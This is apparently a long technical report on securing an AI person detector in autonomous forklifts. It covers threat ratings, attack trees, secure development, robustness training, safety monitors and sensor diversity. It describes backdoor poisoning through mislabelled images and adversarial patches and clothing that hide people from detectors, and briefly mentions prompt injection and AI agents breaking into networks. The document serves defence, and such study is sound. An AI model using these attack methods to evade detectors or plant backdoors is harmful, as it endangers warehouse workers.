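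Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also trace how control over one asset gives an attacker control, usually weaker, over the next. An attacker who can change the training data arbitrarily can influence the trained model but cannot dictate its parameters. They therefore start from each vulnerability and work out which assets it affects and how. Engineers can reuse the result when a new kind of attack appears. The case study is a company system that supplies a language model with retrieved documents, so it does not show how well the method works for a machine.

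A model from an outside supplier, such as the forklift's pre-trained detector, is an asset that the maker cannot fully inspect. ISO/SAE 21434 provides for an agreement that divides the security work between customer and supplier. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues add that the maker should state and justify its security assumptions about each bought component, even a closed box. A reviewer can then at least examine the assumption that nobody has planted a backdoor in the model, although stating it doesn't make it true.

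Treatment is also harder. If the update routine skips a check, a programmer can add the missing line and test it. But when a detector overlooks people with a certain pattern on their clothes, there is no faulty line to fix. The data scientist can retrain it on images with the pattern, but retraining adjusts many parameters at once and may make the detector worse at something else, so the maker has to repeat the tests for every other situation. A slightly different pattern may still fool the retrained detector.

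The feasibility ratings rest on very little evidence. The scale measures effort, so engineers can use it without knowing how often attacks happen. But they still have to estimate the effort, and there are few published incidents to check their estimates against. If an analyst believes the poisoning attack takes six weeks instead of four, the points for time rise from 4 to 17, the sum rises from 17 to 30, and the risk value falls from 4 to 2. That two-week difference could lead a maker to leave the risk untreated.

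Breier and Hou found the same instability for hardware attacks that other researchers had already carried out. They rated one of them, an electromagnetic pulse that disrupts a chip's check of its own software, for different attackers:

| Attacker | Sum | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| The first to develop the attack, with unlimited access | 27 | Very low |
| An outsider who follows a published method and must get at someone else's vehicle | 21 | Low |
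| A workshop employee who follows it | 15 | Medium |
| An owner who follows it | 11 | High |

The chip is the same in every row. Breier and Hou advise rating the follower, because vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade and somebody may publish a method in that time. This seems right for the forklift too, because once a pattern that works against its detector is on the internet, the next attacker only has to print it. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, doubt that a single number can represent the attacker's effort for trained models in autonomous vehicles. They end up with four values that engineers must interpret individually.

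A new attack technique can change a risk rating even when the vehicle stays the same. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) compares two ways of feeding false position data to a simulated lane-keeping system. The first requires confidential design data, which the second replaces with a statistical model fitted to recorded network traffic. The car left its lane by practically the same distance in both cases, but the second method reduced the attack effort from 21 points to 8. This raised the attack's feasibility from low to high and the risk value from 3 to 5.

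The same experiment brought out another omission. Crude attacks that the monitoring systems flagged most of the time also received a 5, because the standard calculation takes no account of detection. ud din and Ahmed propose to include it:

$$R = 1 + I \cdot F \cdot E$$

Here $I$ and $F$ are numerical values for impact and feasibility, and $E$ is the share of attacked data samples that the best available monitor fails to flag. The value for the stealthy attack then stays at 4.91, while the value for an attack that replays old data drops to 1.83. Such a reduction would be too large for the forklift, because with 0.8 seconds to spare, an alarm reduces the risk only if it triggers the brake automatically.

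AI tools lower the expertise an attacker needs. In the forklift table, the tampered update scores 14 points, 6 of them because breaking into the server takes an expert. If an AI agent makes the break-in possible for a proficient user, the total falls to 11, feasibility becomes high and the risk value rises to 5. OpenAI's models took over a simulated company network with ease, which suggests that this adjustment is modest. *How Frontier AI Reshapes System-Level Security Risk Dynamics in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a review, concludes that AI reduces the need for expertise, but that attackers still need access to the target and, in industrial plants, an understanding of the process. The points for access should therefore stay the same, but the design-phase points for expertise and time should be reassessed whenever more capable tools appear, which can happen before the first truck leaves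 the factory.

### Linking attack steps to hazards

In a hazard analysis, safety engineers list the ways the machine could hurt someone, then look for malfunctions that could cause that harm. Under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for cars, they rate how severe the injury would be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction is dangerous, and how well the people involved could still avoid harm. An attacker can invalidate the last two ratings by choosing the situation and waiting until the driver looks away. Severity does not depend on who or what caused the accident, so a threat analysis can reuse that rating. Dantas and colleagues derive the safety impact from ISO 26262, as does *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026), another worked example from the car industry.

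*Combating vulnerabilities with standards*, by KAN, a German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, recommends three steps for machinery. Engineers first identify all hazards as if the machine had no protective measures, then add the measures, and then protect those measures against corruption. On the forklift, the hazard is a collision, the measure is the emergency brake with its person detector, and the threat analysis covers what could disable either. Corruption must also not create new hazards. For example, a false detection could make the truck brake hard while carrying a raised load.

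According to DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the draft machinery standard most relevant to the forklift covers both accidental and malicious corruption of hardware, software and data. A pattern on a jacket alters none of these, so a maker that analysed only such corruption could miss evasion.

Joint methods model attacks and malfunctions together. A fault tree has a hazard at the top and its possible causes below, connected by gates. An OR gate means any one cause is enough, and an AND gate means all of them must occur together. An attack tree has the same form, with the attacker's goal at the top and the steps towards it below. In an attack-fault tree, engineers add the attacker's goal as another cause of the hazard.

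*Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that crashes into a person. It assigns illustrative probabilities of 0.7 to a damaged rotor and 0.2 to a miscalculation, either of which is enough to cause the crash. If the causes are independent, the chance of a crash is $1 - 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.76$. An attacker can also cause a crash by flooding the drone's software with messages, but must first identify the right components (0.1) and then generate the traffic (0.8). The probability of completing both steps is 0.08, which raises the chance of a crash only to 0.78. But if someone publishes a list of the components, the 0.1 becomes 1 and the chance of a crash rises to 0.95. A tree of these failures and attack steps lets safety engineers see which step limits the risk, even if they aren't experts on network attacks.

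Researchers disagree about whether it is meaningful to combine the probability of a random failure with that of a deliberate attack. Pekaric and colleagues acknowledge the objection and use their results only to compare configurations of the same system.

Their toolchain, SAFT-GT, builds these trees semi-automatically while the system is running. It records which software components exchange data, looks them up in public vulnerability databases, generates attack trees from the matches and attaches these to fault trees that a safety expert has written by hand. (*Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) describes another tool, which automates the feasibility and impact ratings.) In a laboratory test with a drone, SAFT-GT found 77 relevant vulnerabilities and needed about 15 minutes for a full run. For the forklift, it could help with the update server and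 the onboard computer. It would probably generate nothing for the patterned jacket, because vulnerability databases list flaws in particular software products, not the blind spots of a trained detector.

Pekaric and colleagues presented SAFT-GT in a two-hour workshop to seven researchers, each with at least three years' experience in safety modelling. As a group, the participants knew more about safety than about security. They watched presentations but did not try the tool. Six of them rated the overall approach relevant or very relevant. One was positive about its applicability and six were neutral, although they answered that question before hearing how the tool combines the trees. One participant was sceptical about relying on the calculated figures, since many successful attacks never enter a database. Pekaric and colleagues do not generalise from so few people, yet they write that the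 study confirms the tool's practical applicability, which six neutral answers out of seven do not support.

A British defence project also included the machine's operators in its threat analysis. *Secure-by-design through Integrated Security, Safety and Human Factors*, by Thron, Ki-Aries and colleagues, describes the project, which Bournemouth University and the consultancy Mima carried out with funding from the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. For safety, the team used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which engineers model who or what controls each process and look for commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances. The team also broke the operators' work down into tasks and decisions and noted where fatigue or workload could cause errors. They then linked both analyses to threats and vulnerabilities in CAIRIS, an open-source modelling tool, so that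 they could trace each requirement back to the reasons for it.

A strong login keeps intruders out but may delay an operator who has to act at once. Thron and colleagues found security controls that increased workload during time-critical tasks, and they report that they would have missed some of these conflicts without the safety and human-factors analyses. A similar conflict would arise on the forklift if a false alarm stopped it in front of a fire exit and the driver had to enter a code to release it.

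The project team evaluated the method on one specification, which it analysed and then judged qualitatively for completeness, traceability and coherence. It did not compare the result with an existing requirements document and has not yet tried the method in an operational environment. The team states in its paper that the process made late redesign less likely, but it cannot have measured this because the project stopped at the requirements. A better test would give the same specification to one team that works jointly and another that works separately, and count the dangerous conflicts each finds.

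## Secure development of an AI component from data to updates

The forklift maker has requirements for its person detector from the threat analysis, but it still has to build the detector. Its engineers must collect images, train and test a model, send it to 2,000 trucks and replace it when the warehouses change. An attacker can interfere at each step.

### The joint guidelines and their industrial version

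*Guidelines for secure AI system development*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) with CISA and 21 other agencies, divides this work into four stages: secure design, secure development, secure deployment, and secure operation and maintenance. CISA (2023) announced the guidelines in November of that year as advice on all types of AI systems. They are mainly for providers who use models hosted by an organisation or reached through an external interface, so they contain little about physical machines, but they advise providers to treat AI security risks as critical where a compromise could cause physical damage.

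In its 2025 guidance for industrial plants, CISA keeps the four stages but adapts them for the buyer. The second stage becomes "secure procurement or development", since a plant owner may well buy its AI. At the design stage, the owner verifies that the manufacturer planned for security. Deployment now includes dividing the network into separate zones and checking that the system works as intended. The owner must also agree with the manufacturer, the supplier and any integrator on who is responsible for what.

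For the forklift maker, the four stages break down into eleven steps. Several of the records contain a hash, a short code computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes. "Established" means that makers of ordinary software already work this way.

| Step | Who does what | Record | Attack it answers | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Safety and security engineers turn the threat analysis into testable requirements | Requirements and reasons | All | Established |
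| Buying, adapting or building | Security engineer examines each possible supplier | Assessment, reasons for the choice | Supply-chain compromise | Established |
| Data collection | Data scientist logs the origin and labellers of every image | Log, hash of each batch | Poisoning, backdoors | New |
| Training environment | Security engineer limits who can change data, settings and models | Access log, settings, hash of the model | Poisoning by an insider, model theft | Established |
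| Imported models and libraries | Embedded developer checks versions and opens files in isolation | List of parts with hashes | Supply-chain compromise | Established for libraries, partly new for models |
| Attack testing | A separate team tries to fool the trained model | Patterns and results | Evasion | New |
| Signed release | Security engineer signs the approved model | Signature, version number | Tampered updates | Established |
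| Deployment | Embedded developer updates a few trucks, then the rest | Version on each truck | Whatever the tests missed | Established |
| Monitoring | Data scientist examines missed people and needless braking | Logs with images | Evasion, undetected backdoors | Partly new |
| Retraining | The whole team repeats the steps from data collection onward | A complete new set of records | Poisoning through new data | New |
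| Retirement | Embedded developer erases models and keys | List of erased trucks | Model theft | Established |

Six of the eleven steps are established practice, which fits Lai and Spring's advice to begin with existing security work. The new steps deal with the training data and the behaviour a model learns from it. Nobody can review that behaviour line by line as they would a program's code.

### What to build and where to get it

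NCSC wants providers to be confident that AI suits the task, and CISA tells plant owners to check whether an established technology would meet the need. If a truck works only in a fenced aisle, a switch that cuts the motor when the gate opens protects people without an AI model, and it works regardless of what they are wearing. In an open warehouse, the maker has fewer alternatives to AI.

The specification has to include protected storage for the signature key and enough memory for two models, so that the truck can keep the old one while it checks the new one. The truck also needs spare computing power in case a more robust model is slower.

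CISA distinguishes three ways to obtain an AI system. Building it in-house gives the maker complete control over the design, but requires many images and people who know how to train a model on them. Buying a finished product takes the least work, but the maker has to trust what the vendor says about the training data. The forklift maker has chosen the third way, adapting a supplier's model by training it further on warehouse images, so it controls only the last part of the training. NCSC recommends examining a supplier's own security before making such a choice.

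### Data, training environment and imported models

Training data determines how a model behaves, so changing the data in effect changes the program. For each batch of images, the data scientist therefore records the warehouse, the camera, the date and the labellers, and stores a hash of the images and labels. If someone later alters a label, the hash no longer matches, but it cannot reveal labels that were falsified before the hash was computed.

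An attacker may need to alter only a small part of the data. *CIS-BA* (2025) describes a backdoor in an object detector, with an everyday pose as its trigger. The attack's success rate levelled off once about one per cent of the training images were poisoned. The detector's accuracy on normal images remained stable, so a maker that checked only accuracy would not have noticed the backdoor. The greatest danger for the forklift is what *ODPure* (2026) calls an object disappearance attack, in which the trigger makes the detector fail to detect a person.

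*BadDet+* (2026) reports, however, that earlier disappearance attacks had limited practical effect, and that some failed even with a much larger share of poisoned data. If poisoned data alone is often not enough, an attacker gains a lot from access to the training process.

The maker protects that process with ordinary access control. Few people have accounts, research and release builds run on separate systems, and a log shows who changed what. NCSC also advises developers to compute hashes or signatures of datasets, model files and checkpoints (copies saved during training) as soon as training ends. After a break-in, the data scientist can return to the last files whose hashes match the recorded ones.

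Loading an imported model file can run code hidden inside it, so NCSC recommends treating these files as untrusted third-party code, scanning them and opening them in isolation. A scan may find malicious code, but it won't find a backdoor, which exists only in the model's parameter values.

Researchers have also built scanners for backdoors, but most assume that the model gives each image a single label. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that this assumption does not hold for object detectors, which can report many objects at once. It also notes that ODSCAN, a scanner made for object detectors, fails when an attack is not tied to a specific pair of object classes. The forklift maker therefore can't prove that its supplier's model is clean, but it can choose a supplier with good records and test the triggers it can think of.

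### What robustness training guarantees

Adversarial training is the most widely studied way to make a model itself more resistant to evasion. A computer attacks the model during training, and the model learns from the altered images. Let $x$, $y$, $d$ and $e$ stand for the image, the right answer, the attacker's change and its largest size, as before. With $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $L$ for a measure of how wrong an answer is, the training aims for

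$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert d \rVert \le e} L\big(f_\theta(x+d),\, y\big)\right].$$

The inner part is a search for the change that makes the model most wrong on a given image. The outer part adjusts the parameters to minimize the average error ($\mathbb{E}$) after such changes. A complete search would take far too long, so the computer takes a few steps in a direction likely to increase the error and uses the resulting change. Adversarial training therefore makes the model better at resisting attacks similar to those in its training but does not guarantee protection, since a longer search or another kind of change may still succeed.

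In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a detector and tested how well it found people. During training, each object had a 50 per cent chance of carrying a patch, limited to the areas where the model was most sensitive. A faint disturbance also covered the whole image. The combination mattered because a detector trained on plain square patches alone had an average precision of only 1.6 out of 100 when people wore clothing with an adversarial texture. Average precision rewards a detector for finding people and penalises false alarms.

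Certified robustness provides an actual proof, though only about one image at a time. Suppose a model's score $g(x)$ is positive for "person" and negative for "no person". Its designers have limited its sensitivity, so that a change of size $\lVert d \rVert$ moves the score by at most $K\lVert d \rVert$. The answer then cannot flip as long as

$$\lVert d \rVert < \frac{|g(x)|}{K}.$$

If the score is 0.3 and $K$ is 1, no change smaller than 0.3 can hide the person. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes image classifiers of this kind with up to two billion parameters and reports their certified accuracy, which is the share of test images for which the model's answer is both correct and provably stable.

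These proofs cover only tiny changes to an image. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smaller of the two limits that Hu and colleagues use on large images is 36/255, or about 0.14. A printed patch that changes 10,000 pixel values by 0.5 each has a size of 50, about 350 times that limit, so the certificate doesn't apply to the patterned jacket.

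Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) add in *Position* that a certificate doesn't show that the answer is right. If an attack has already hidden a person, the wrong answer "no person" can come with a valid certificate. They also want only trusted people to see certificates, because an attacker can learn from them where not to search.

Randomized smoothing, another way to obtain certificates, works with almost any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and counts how often the model gives each answer. According to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), certification typically takes tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy copies. At 20 camera images a second, the truck's small computer would have to run the model 200,000 times a second even with only 10,000 copies of each image.

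*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with standard ones. The table below lists the most robust of them, alongside results from Hu and colleagues and from Li and colleagues. The figures are percentages of correct answers for classifiers and average precision for detectors.

| Model | Change to the image | Ordinary images | Attacked or certified |
|---|---|---|---|
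| Adversarially trained classifier, small images, 10 classes (Bunzel) | Every pixel value by up to 8/255 | 93.6 | 75.3 |
| Adversarially trained classifier, larger images, 1,000 classes (Bunzel) | Every pixel value by up to 4/255 | 78.8 | 62.1 |
| Certified classifier, small images, 10 classes (Hu and colleagues) | Length up to 36/255 | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| Certified classifier, larger images, 1,000 classes (Hu and colleagues) | Length up to 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
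| The same design, trained for larger changes (Hu and colleagues) | Length up to 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| Standard detector (Li and colleagues) | Patch on the person | 96.2 | 37.3 |
| Adversarially trained detector (Li and colleagues) | Patch on the person | 95.4 | 77.6 |
| Standard detector (Li and colleagues) | Textured clothing | 86.4 | 0.2 |
| Adversarially trained detector (Li and colleagues) | Textured clothing | 92.5 | 60.2 |

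The certified classifier's 81.7 per cent applies to much smaller changes than the 75.3 per cent in the first row, so it is not a better result. When all 3,072 values of a small image change by 8/255, the length of the change is about 1.7, twelve times the certified limit. The adversarially trained classifiers in Bunzel's comparison are not new, as the latest dates from 2024.

No known training method eliminates evasion. Li and colleagues made their detector far more robust, but an attacker who knows the detector can still hide many people from it. The benefit also varies between detectors, and the same method raised another detector's score against patches only from 53.9 to 58.0. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a detector designed for robustness that still scores at least 20 points lower under attack than on ordinary images.

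Making a model more robust usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel's two most robust classifiers are 5.9 and 12.2 points less accurate on ordinary images than the best standard ones. Among classifiers with the same architecture, the average loss ranges from 4 to 14 points, depending on the benchmark. The loss seems smaller for detectors. Li and colleagues' detector lost 0.8 points on one set of ordinary images and gained 6.1 on the other. *LipSSD* (2026) reports a drop from 78.7 to 74.7 on driving images for a detector with limited sensitivity.

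Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose adversarial training raises the forklift's ordinary failures from one to two per million encounters and lowers an attack's chance of success from 50 to 20 per cent. Under the earlier formula, the training then reduces the overall probability of failure only if more than about one encounter in 300,000 involves an attack, so it would make the forklift more dangerous in a warehouse that nobody attacks.

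### Testing against attack

Without robustness training, a current detector can be easy to fool. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, developed a separate patch to fool each of eleven models. The patch was half as wide as the person, or smaller if the person was wider than tall. The patch for YOLO26s, a compact detector, made it fail on 65.3 per cent of the images. They counted only images in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey patch, so the pattern caused the failures, not the covering of clothing. The forklift maker should also use a plain grey patch as a control in its tests with a dummy.

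In most of these failures, YOLO26s detected no person at all. In the rest, it located the person in the wrong place, which might still trigger the forklift's brake if that place was in the danger zone. Failure rates ranged from 9.2 to 78.3 per cent across the eleven models, so choosing a model is also a security decision. But a low rate shows only that this attack had little effect on that model.

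Liang and colleagues had full access to every model and inserted the patches digitally. Li and colleagues, who also tested mainly on digital images, argue that attacks usually work less well in the physical world, where printing and lighting introduce errors. They also tested recorded videos of people in adversarial clothing, and their detector found the people in most frames. Digital tests are a cheap first step for the maker. CISA recommends starting on test infrastructure, then using realistic systems with real hardware, and testing in production last. The forklift's maker would start with recorded images, then test the onboard computer on a bench, and then test a forklift with a dummy on a closed track.

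Testing with weak attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites Croce and Hein, who re-tested more than 50 defended models with a stronger set of attacks and found that most had been overrated by more than 10 percentage points. Li and colleagues found much the same with ten defences that don't use adversarial training, such as filters that mask suspicious parts of an image. When attacks were adapted to the defence, none scored above 6 against textured clothing. NCSC lists free testing tools, including IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Microsoft's Counterfit. Such tools can run known attacks, but the maker still needs someone who can adapt an attack to its own defence.

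### Release, operation and retirement

The security engineer signs the model after it has passed its tests. A truck will install a poisoned model if its signature is valid, so the maker should keep the signing key in protected hardware and require two people to approve each use of the key.

The NCSC recommends automatic updates by default. That suits a web service better than a forklift, which must not change its braking behaviour mid-shift. A sensible compromise is for the forklift to download the model automatically but install it only when parked, at a time the customer has agreed to.

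NCSC advises providers to monitor a system's inputs and outputs during operation for attacks and for gradual changes in the data. The truck can't send every image to the maker, but it can save a few seconds of video whenever the driver brakes hard and the detector has reported nobody. If several of these events happen beside the same sign, the data scientist has a reason to suspect a backdoor. The videos show employees, so the maker also has to follow privacy rules. There are only 0.8 seconds to spare, so this monitoring can't prevent the first accident, and the maker also needs protections outside the model.

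NCSC advises testing and evaluating major updates like new versions, because retraining can change a model's behaviour. CISA recommends continuously refining models with new operating data. This can correct mistakes, but it also gives an attacker regular opportunities to poison the model. The trucks should therefore send images to the maker, which checks them before training, and should never learn on their own.

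NCSC says little about retirement beyond advising providers to plan for it. For the forklift maker, the main danger is that a scrapped truck still contains a working model. Someone could extract the model and use it to develop patterns to fool every truck that runs the same version. The embedded developer should erase the model and revoke the truck's access to the update server, while the maker should keep its own records in case an old accident comes to court.

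### One update, from new images to release

Suppose the trucks run version 7 of the model, and drivers report that it often misses people in dark coats beside the racks. The maker collects 8,000 new images from customers' warehouses, in 20 batches of 400, and adds them to 12,000 old ones. Two contractors label every new image independently. They normally disagree on about 2 per cent of the images, or 8 per batch.

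An employee of one contractor wants to plant a backdoor and leaves out the people next to a yellow sign in 240 images, 1.2 per cent of the training set. The other contractor marks them. If the 240 images are in four batches, each of these batches has about 68 disagreements between the contractors instead of 8. The maker quarantines any batch with more than 20, so none of the four reaches training. The data scientist uses the log to find out who labelled them and has that person's earlier work checked as well.

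The data scientist trains a candidate for version 8 on the corrected images. It now finds the people in dark coats, but when the separate team develops new patterns against it, the truck hits the dummy in 2 of 300 test runs. More adversarial training produces a second candidate, and the team has to develop its patterns again because the earlier ones were made for the first candidate. With the second candidate, the truck stops in all 300 runs.

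The maker must also record how many candidates it tests. If ten candidates each fail in 1 per cent of runs, the chance that at least one passes all 300 runs is about 40 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single candidate. The test report should therefore list the failed candidates, and a maker with many of them should run a longer final test.

Two people approve the release, the security engineer signs version 8, and 20 trucks receive it two weeks before the others.

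Comparing the contractors' labels would not catch an attacker at a customer's site who puts the yellow sign in empty aisles before the camera passes. Hundreds of images would then show the sign and no people, and both contractors would correctly report that nobody is there. The model may still learn to expect nobody near the sign, although earlier poisoning attacks had mixed results, so it is uncertain whether this would work. The track tests would reveal the problem only if someone happened to put the sign next to the dummy. Limiting the number of images from any one site would make the attack harder.

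If the saved videos later reveal the pattern, the maker will want to return to version 7 immediately. However, the trucks can only install models with a higher version number than the current one, a rule meant to stop attackers from reinstalling outdated models. The security engineer therefore has to sign the version 7 model again as version 9.

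## Limiting the harm a compromised AI component can do

Adversarial training does not eliminate evasion, so the maker should design the rest of the truck on the assumption that attackers will sometimes deceive the model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as separating a learned component's capability from its authority. The component may propose any action, but the machine carries it out only while separate checks allow it.

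### How a safety monitor works

The usual design, called Simplex, dates from the 1990s, when engineers wanted to try out new control software on dangerous equipment. A complex controller normally runs the machine. A safety monitor watches the machine and, if necessary, hands control to a much simpler controller that engineers can verify.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system for a small rover that a neural network steered along a laboratory corridor. Ten times a second, the monitor discards lidar points above the rover's height and reduces the rest to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to each side. The monitor uses no camera and no trained model. If an obstacle enters the outermost of three zones around the rover, the safe controller limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second, and in the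 middle zone to 1 metre per second. If an obstacle enters the innermost zone, the rover stops, and a person has to acknowledge the stop before the neural network regains control.

When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. Nesti and colleagues also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The monitor cut the excess speed near the walls, and the rover reached the end of the corridor without a collision. The researchers concede that this simulation may not count as a proper cyberattack. It also didn't interfere with the lidar, the monitor's own sensor, so the test shows that the monitor can restrain a manipulated controller, but not that it can withstand an attack on that sensor.

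The monitor has to act while the safe controller can still prevent an accident. *Certified Control* (2021) calls the states in which this is possible the recovery region. For the forklift, the region follows from the stopping distance. Suppose its monitor also measures ten times a second. A person may step out just after a measurement, so the delay $t$ grows from 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, and the truck needs 3.1 metres to stop from 2.8 metres per second. At a clear distance $D$ and with deceleration $a$, the highest speed from which it can still stop in time is

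$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{(at)^2 + 2aD} - at.$$

With the earlier deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the speed limit is 2.1 metres per second at a distance of 2 metres, 1.4 at 1 metre and 0.8 at half a metre. A monitor that enforced a full stop 3.1 metres from every object would make the truck useless, because a forklift has to drive up to pallets. With a speed limit that falls as the distance shrinks, the truck can approach them slowly. The monitor can't distinguish a pallet from a person, so it slows the truck for both.

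The maker must also decide when the AI gets control back. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) says that in the traditional Simplex design, the safe controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. The paper adds a rule for returning control and retrains the neural controller while the system is in use. This is attractive after a random error, but after an attack the deceptive pattern may still be in view. The forklift should therefore wait for the driver before returning control to the AI, and its model should still not learn on its own.

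### What the AI may command and reach

The forklift's detector should be able to request braking but not to release the brake or raise the speed limit. A compromised detector can then stop the truck needlessly or fail to stop it. The monitor is meant to handle the second case.

Language models need tighter limits. CISA warns against letting them make safety decisions because they are unreliable, and prompt injection adds another reason, since an attacker may be able to choose which wrong answer the model gives. The warning does not rule out language models that advise people, but some decisions that may not look safety-related, such as choosing the forklifts' routes, also affect safety. A fixed rule in ordinary code can still reject every route through a pedestrian aisle, even if an attacker has manipulated the model.

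These limits only hold if an attacker who takes over the AI cannot reach the parts that enforce them. On the rover, the neural network and the monitor share a computer, but a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines, keeps them apart. Only the monitor's side controls the motors, and that side has no internet access. The two sides exchange data through two one-way memory buffers. To set up this separation, Nesti and colleagues had to learn specialised tools, divide the sensors and ports between the two sides, and adjust the communication several times before it worked properly.

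A plant does the same on a larger scale with zones, which are groups of devices with similar protection needs, and conduits, the few controlled connections between them. The office of the US Defense Department's chief information officer (DoD CIO) names both as a focus of a security guide for OT. CISA recommends that the plant push data out to an AI model without giving the model lasting access to the plant. Data that goes on to the business network should flow one way, so that an intruder who controls a maintenance model there can't send commands back to a pump. The intruder could still make the model give harmful recommendations to the pump's operators.

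Human approval is meant to catch such recommendations. CISA suggests reviewing them like any other proposed change to the plant, and training operators to check AI outputs against other sensors or their own senses. Operators also need to know how many alarms to expect for each real fault. If a model checks 10,000 readings, one of which shows a real fault, and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the others, operators receive about 100 false alarms along with the real one. After a few weeks, they may approve or dismiss everything without looking. Reliance on AI can also erode the manual skills that operators need when it fails.

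The last way to limit harm is to make the machine able to run without the AI. CISA wants owners to set thresholds at which a plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, and to include ways of bypassing or replacing the AI in their plans for safety and security incidents. The forklift could have a mode that switches the detector off and limits the truck to 1.4 metres per second, a speed from which it can stop in about a metre. If the maker discovers a backdoor in the model, its customers can keep all 2,000 trucks moving while they wait for the update. Without such a mode, many warehouses would have to close or keep using a detector they know is compromised.

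### How little architectural guidance there was

In 2024, a developer would have found little advice of this kind in one place. For *Designing Secure AI-based Systems* (2024), Schneider, Saha and colleagues carried out a multi-vocal literature review, which covers both academic papers and publications by other organisations. They searched the publications of 20 bodies that practitioners consult, including NIST, NCSC and CISA, and examined 42 promising documents. None contained architectural guidance that met their criteria. They also selected three academic papers from 1,161, and all three were reviews of other research.

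These three papers yielded 16 guidelines. One is to provide a mode switch that lets users turn the AI's automatic actions into suggestions they review first. Others are to run several AI components side by side, watch for discrepancies between them, control who can use their outputs, and keep a machine-readable record of all components (a bill of materials). Security is among the stated reasons for only 8 of the 16 guidelines. Only one guideline, to provide enough computing power and memory, appears in more than one of the papers.

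Schneider and colleagues were surprised to find no guideline for what they call the business logic, the part of a system that turns the AI's output into action. In the forklift, this part should limit what the detector can make the machine do. They found no guideline partly because they excluded papers about a single industry, such as cars or aircraft, unless the findings were general, and much of the work on safety monitors comes from those industries. The advice existed, but a developer outside those industries might not have known where to look. CISA's guidance of December 2025 has since filled part of the gap for industrial plants.

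One guideline is to deploy identical AI components in parallel so that the system can tolerate a malicious or defective one. This helps if an attacker has tampered with a single copy, but not against a patterned jacket that fools the AI, because every copy has the same weakness. *Perception Simplex* (2022) makes the same point about algorithmic faults in general.

### Two sensors and one trick

Suppose the forklift has a camera and a lidar, each of which misses a person once in 1,000 encounters. Let $p$ be the probability that the first sensor misses the person and $q$ the probability that the second does too, given that the first has. Both miss with probability

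$$P = p \cdot q.$$

If the failures are independent, $q$ is also one in 1,000 and $P$ is one in a million. If one in ten of the camera's misses has a cause that also defeats the lidar, such as thick dust, $P$ is about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. If an attacker brings an object that reliably deceives both sensors, $p$ and $q$ are both close to 1, and the second sensor adds almost no protection.

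Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, made a traffic cone with a slightly altered shape that looks worn or broken. The shape changes both the camera's pixels and the lidar's points. In tests on recorded driving scenes, their objects evaded the combined camera and lidar detection in two open-source driving systems more than 90 per cent of the time. A printed version evaded detection with a real lidar in 107 of 108 measurements. In a simulator, a car running one of the systems hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and a normal cone in none. The attack assumed full knowledge of the software, but objects made against one method of combining the sensors also evaded others in about 75 per cent of cases.

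In these experiments, the lidar's laser still hit the cone, but a neural network failed to recognise an obstacle in the resulting points. Although the two sensors were physically different, both signals went through trained models that an attacker could deceive in the same way. A monitor like the rover's, which reads distances directly from the points, would probably have detected that something was in the way.

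A system that combines sensors can still depend largely on one of them. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five systems that combine camera and radar, using recorded data in which they disturbed one sensor at a time. Blurring or distorting the camera image severely degraded both object detection and distance estimates, although the radar data was intact. Disturbing the radar had much less effect, which they attribute mainly to the systems' heavy reliance on detailed camera images. They measured overall accuracy rather than how often the systems missed people, so their results don't give a value for $q$, but $q$ was clearly not one in 1,000.

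Attackers can also coordinate two methods. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, simulated an attack that combined an infrared laser with false lidar signals to create phantom obstacles.

For real diversity, the two channels should therefore measure different physical properties, and at least one should work without a trained model. They should run on separate hardware and receive updates by separate routes, so that one break-in does not reach both. Each channel should also be able to trigger the brake alone, because a program that merges their data first may discount the correct one. The maker can test the diversity by taking 300 patterned dummies that the camera has missed and counting how many the lidar also misses. If the lidar misses none, $q$ is probably below 1 per cent for attacks of that kind, but this estimate does not cover objects built to deceive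 both sensors.

If either of two channels can brake alone, an attacker must deceive both to cause a collision but only one to cause a needless stop. With three channels and a majority vote, the attacker must deceive two for either purpose. The third channel protects production better, but it costs more and doesn't make a collision harder to cause.

### When the monitor is the target or stopping is dangerous

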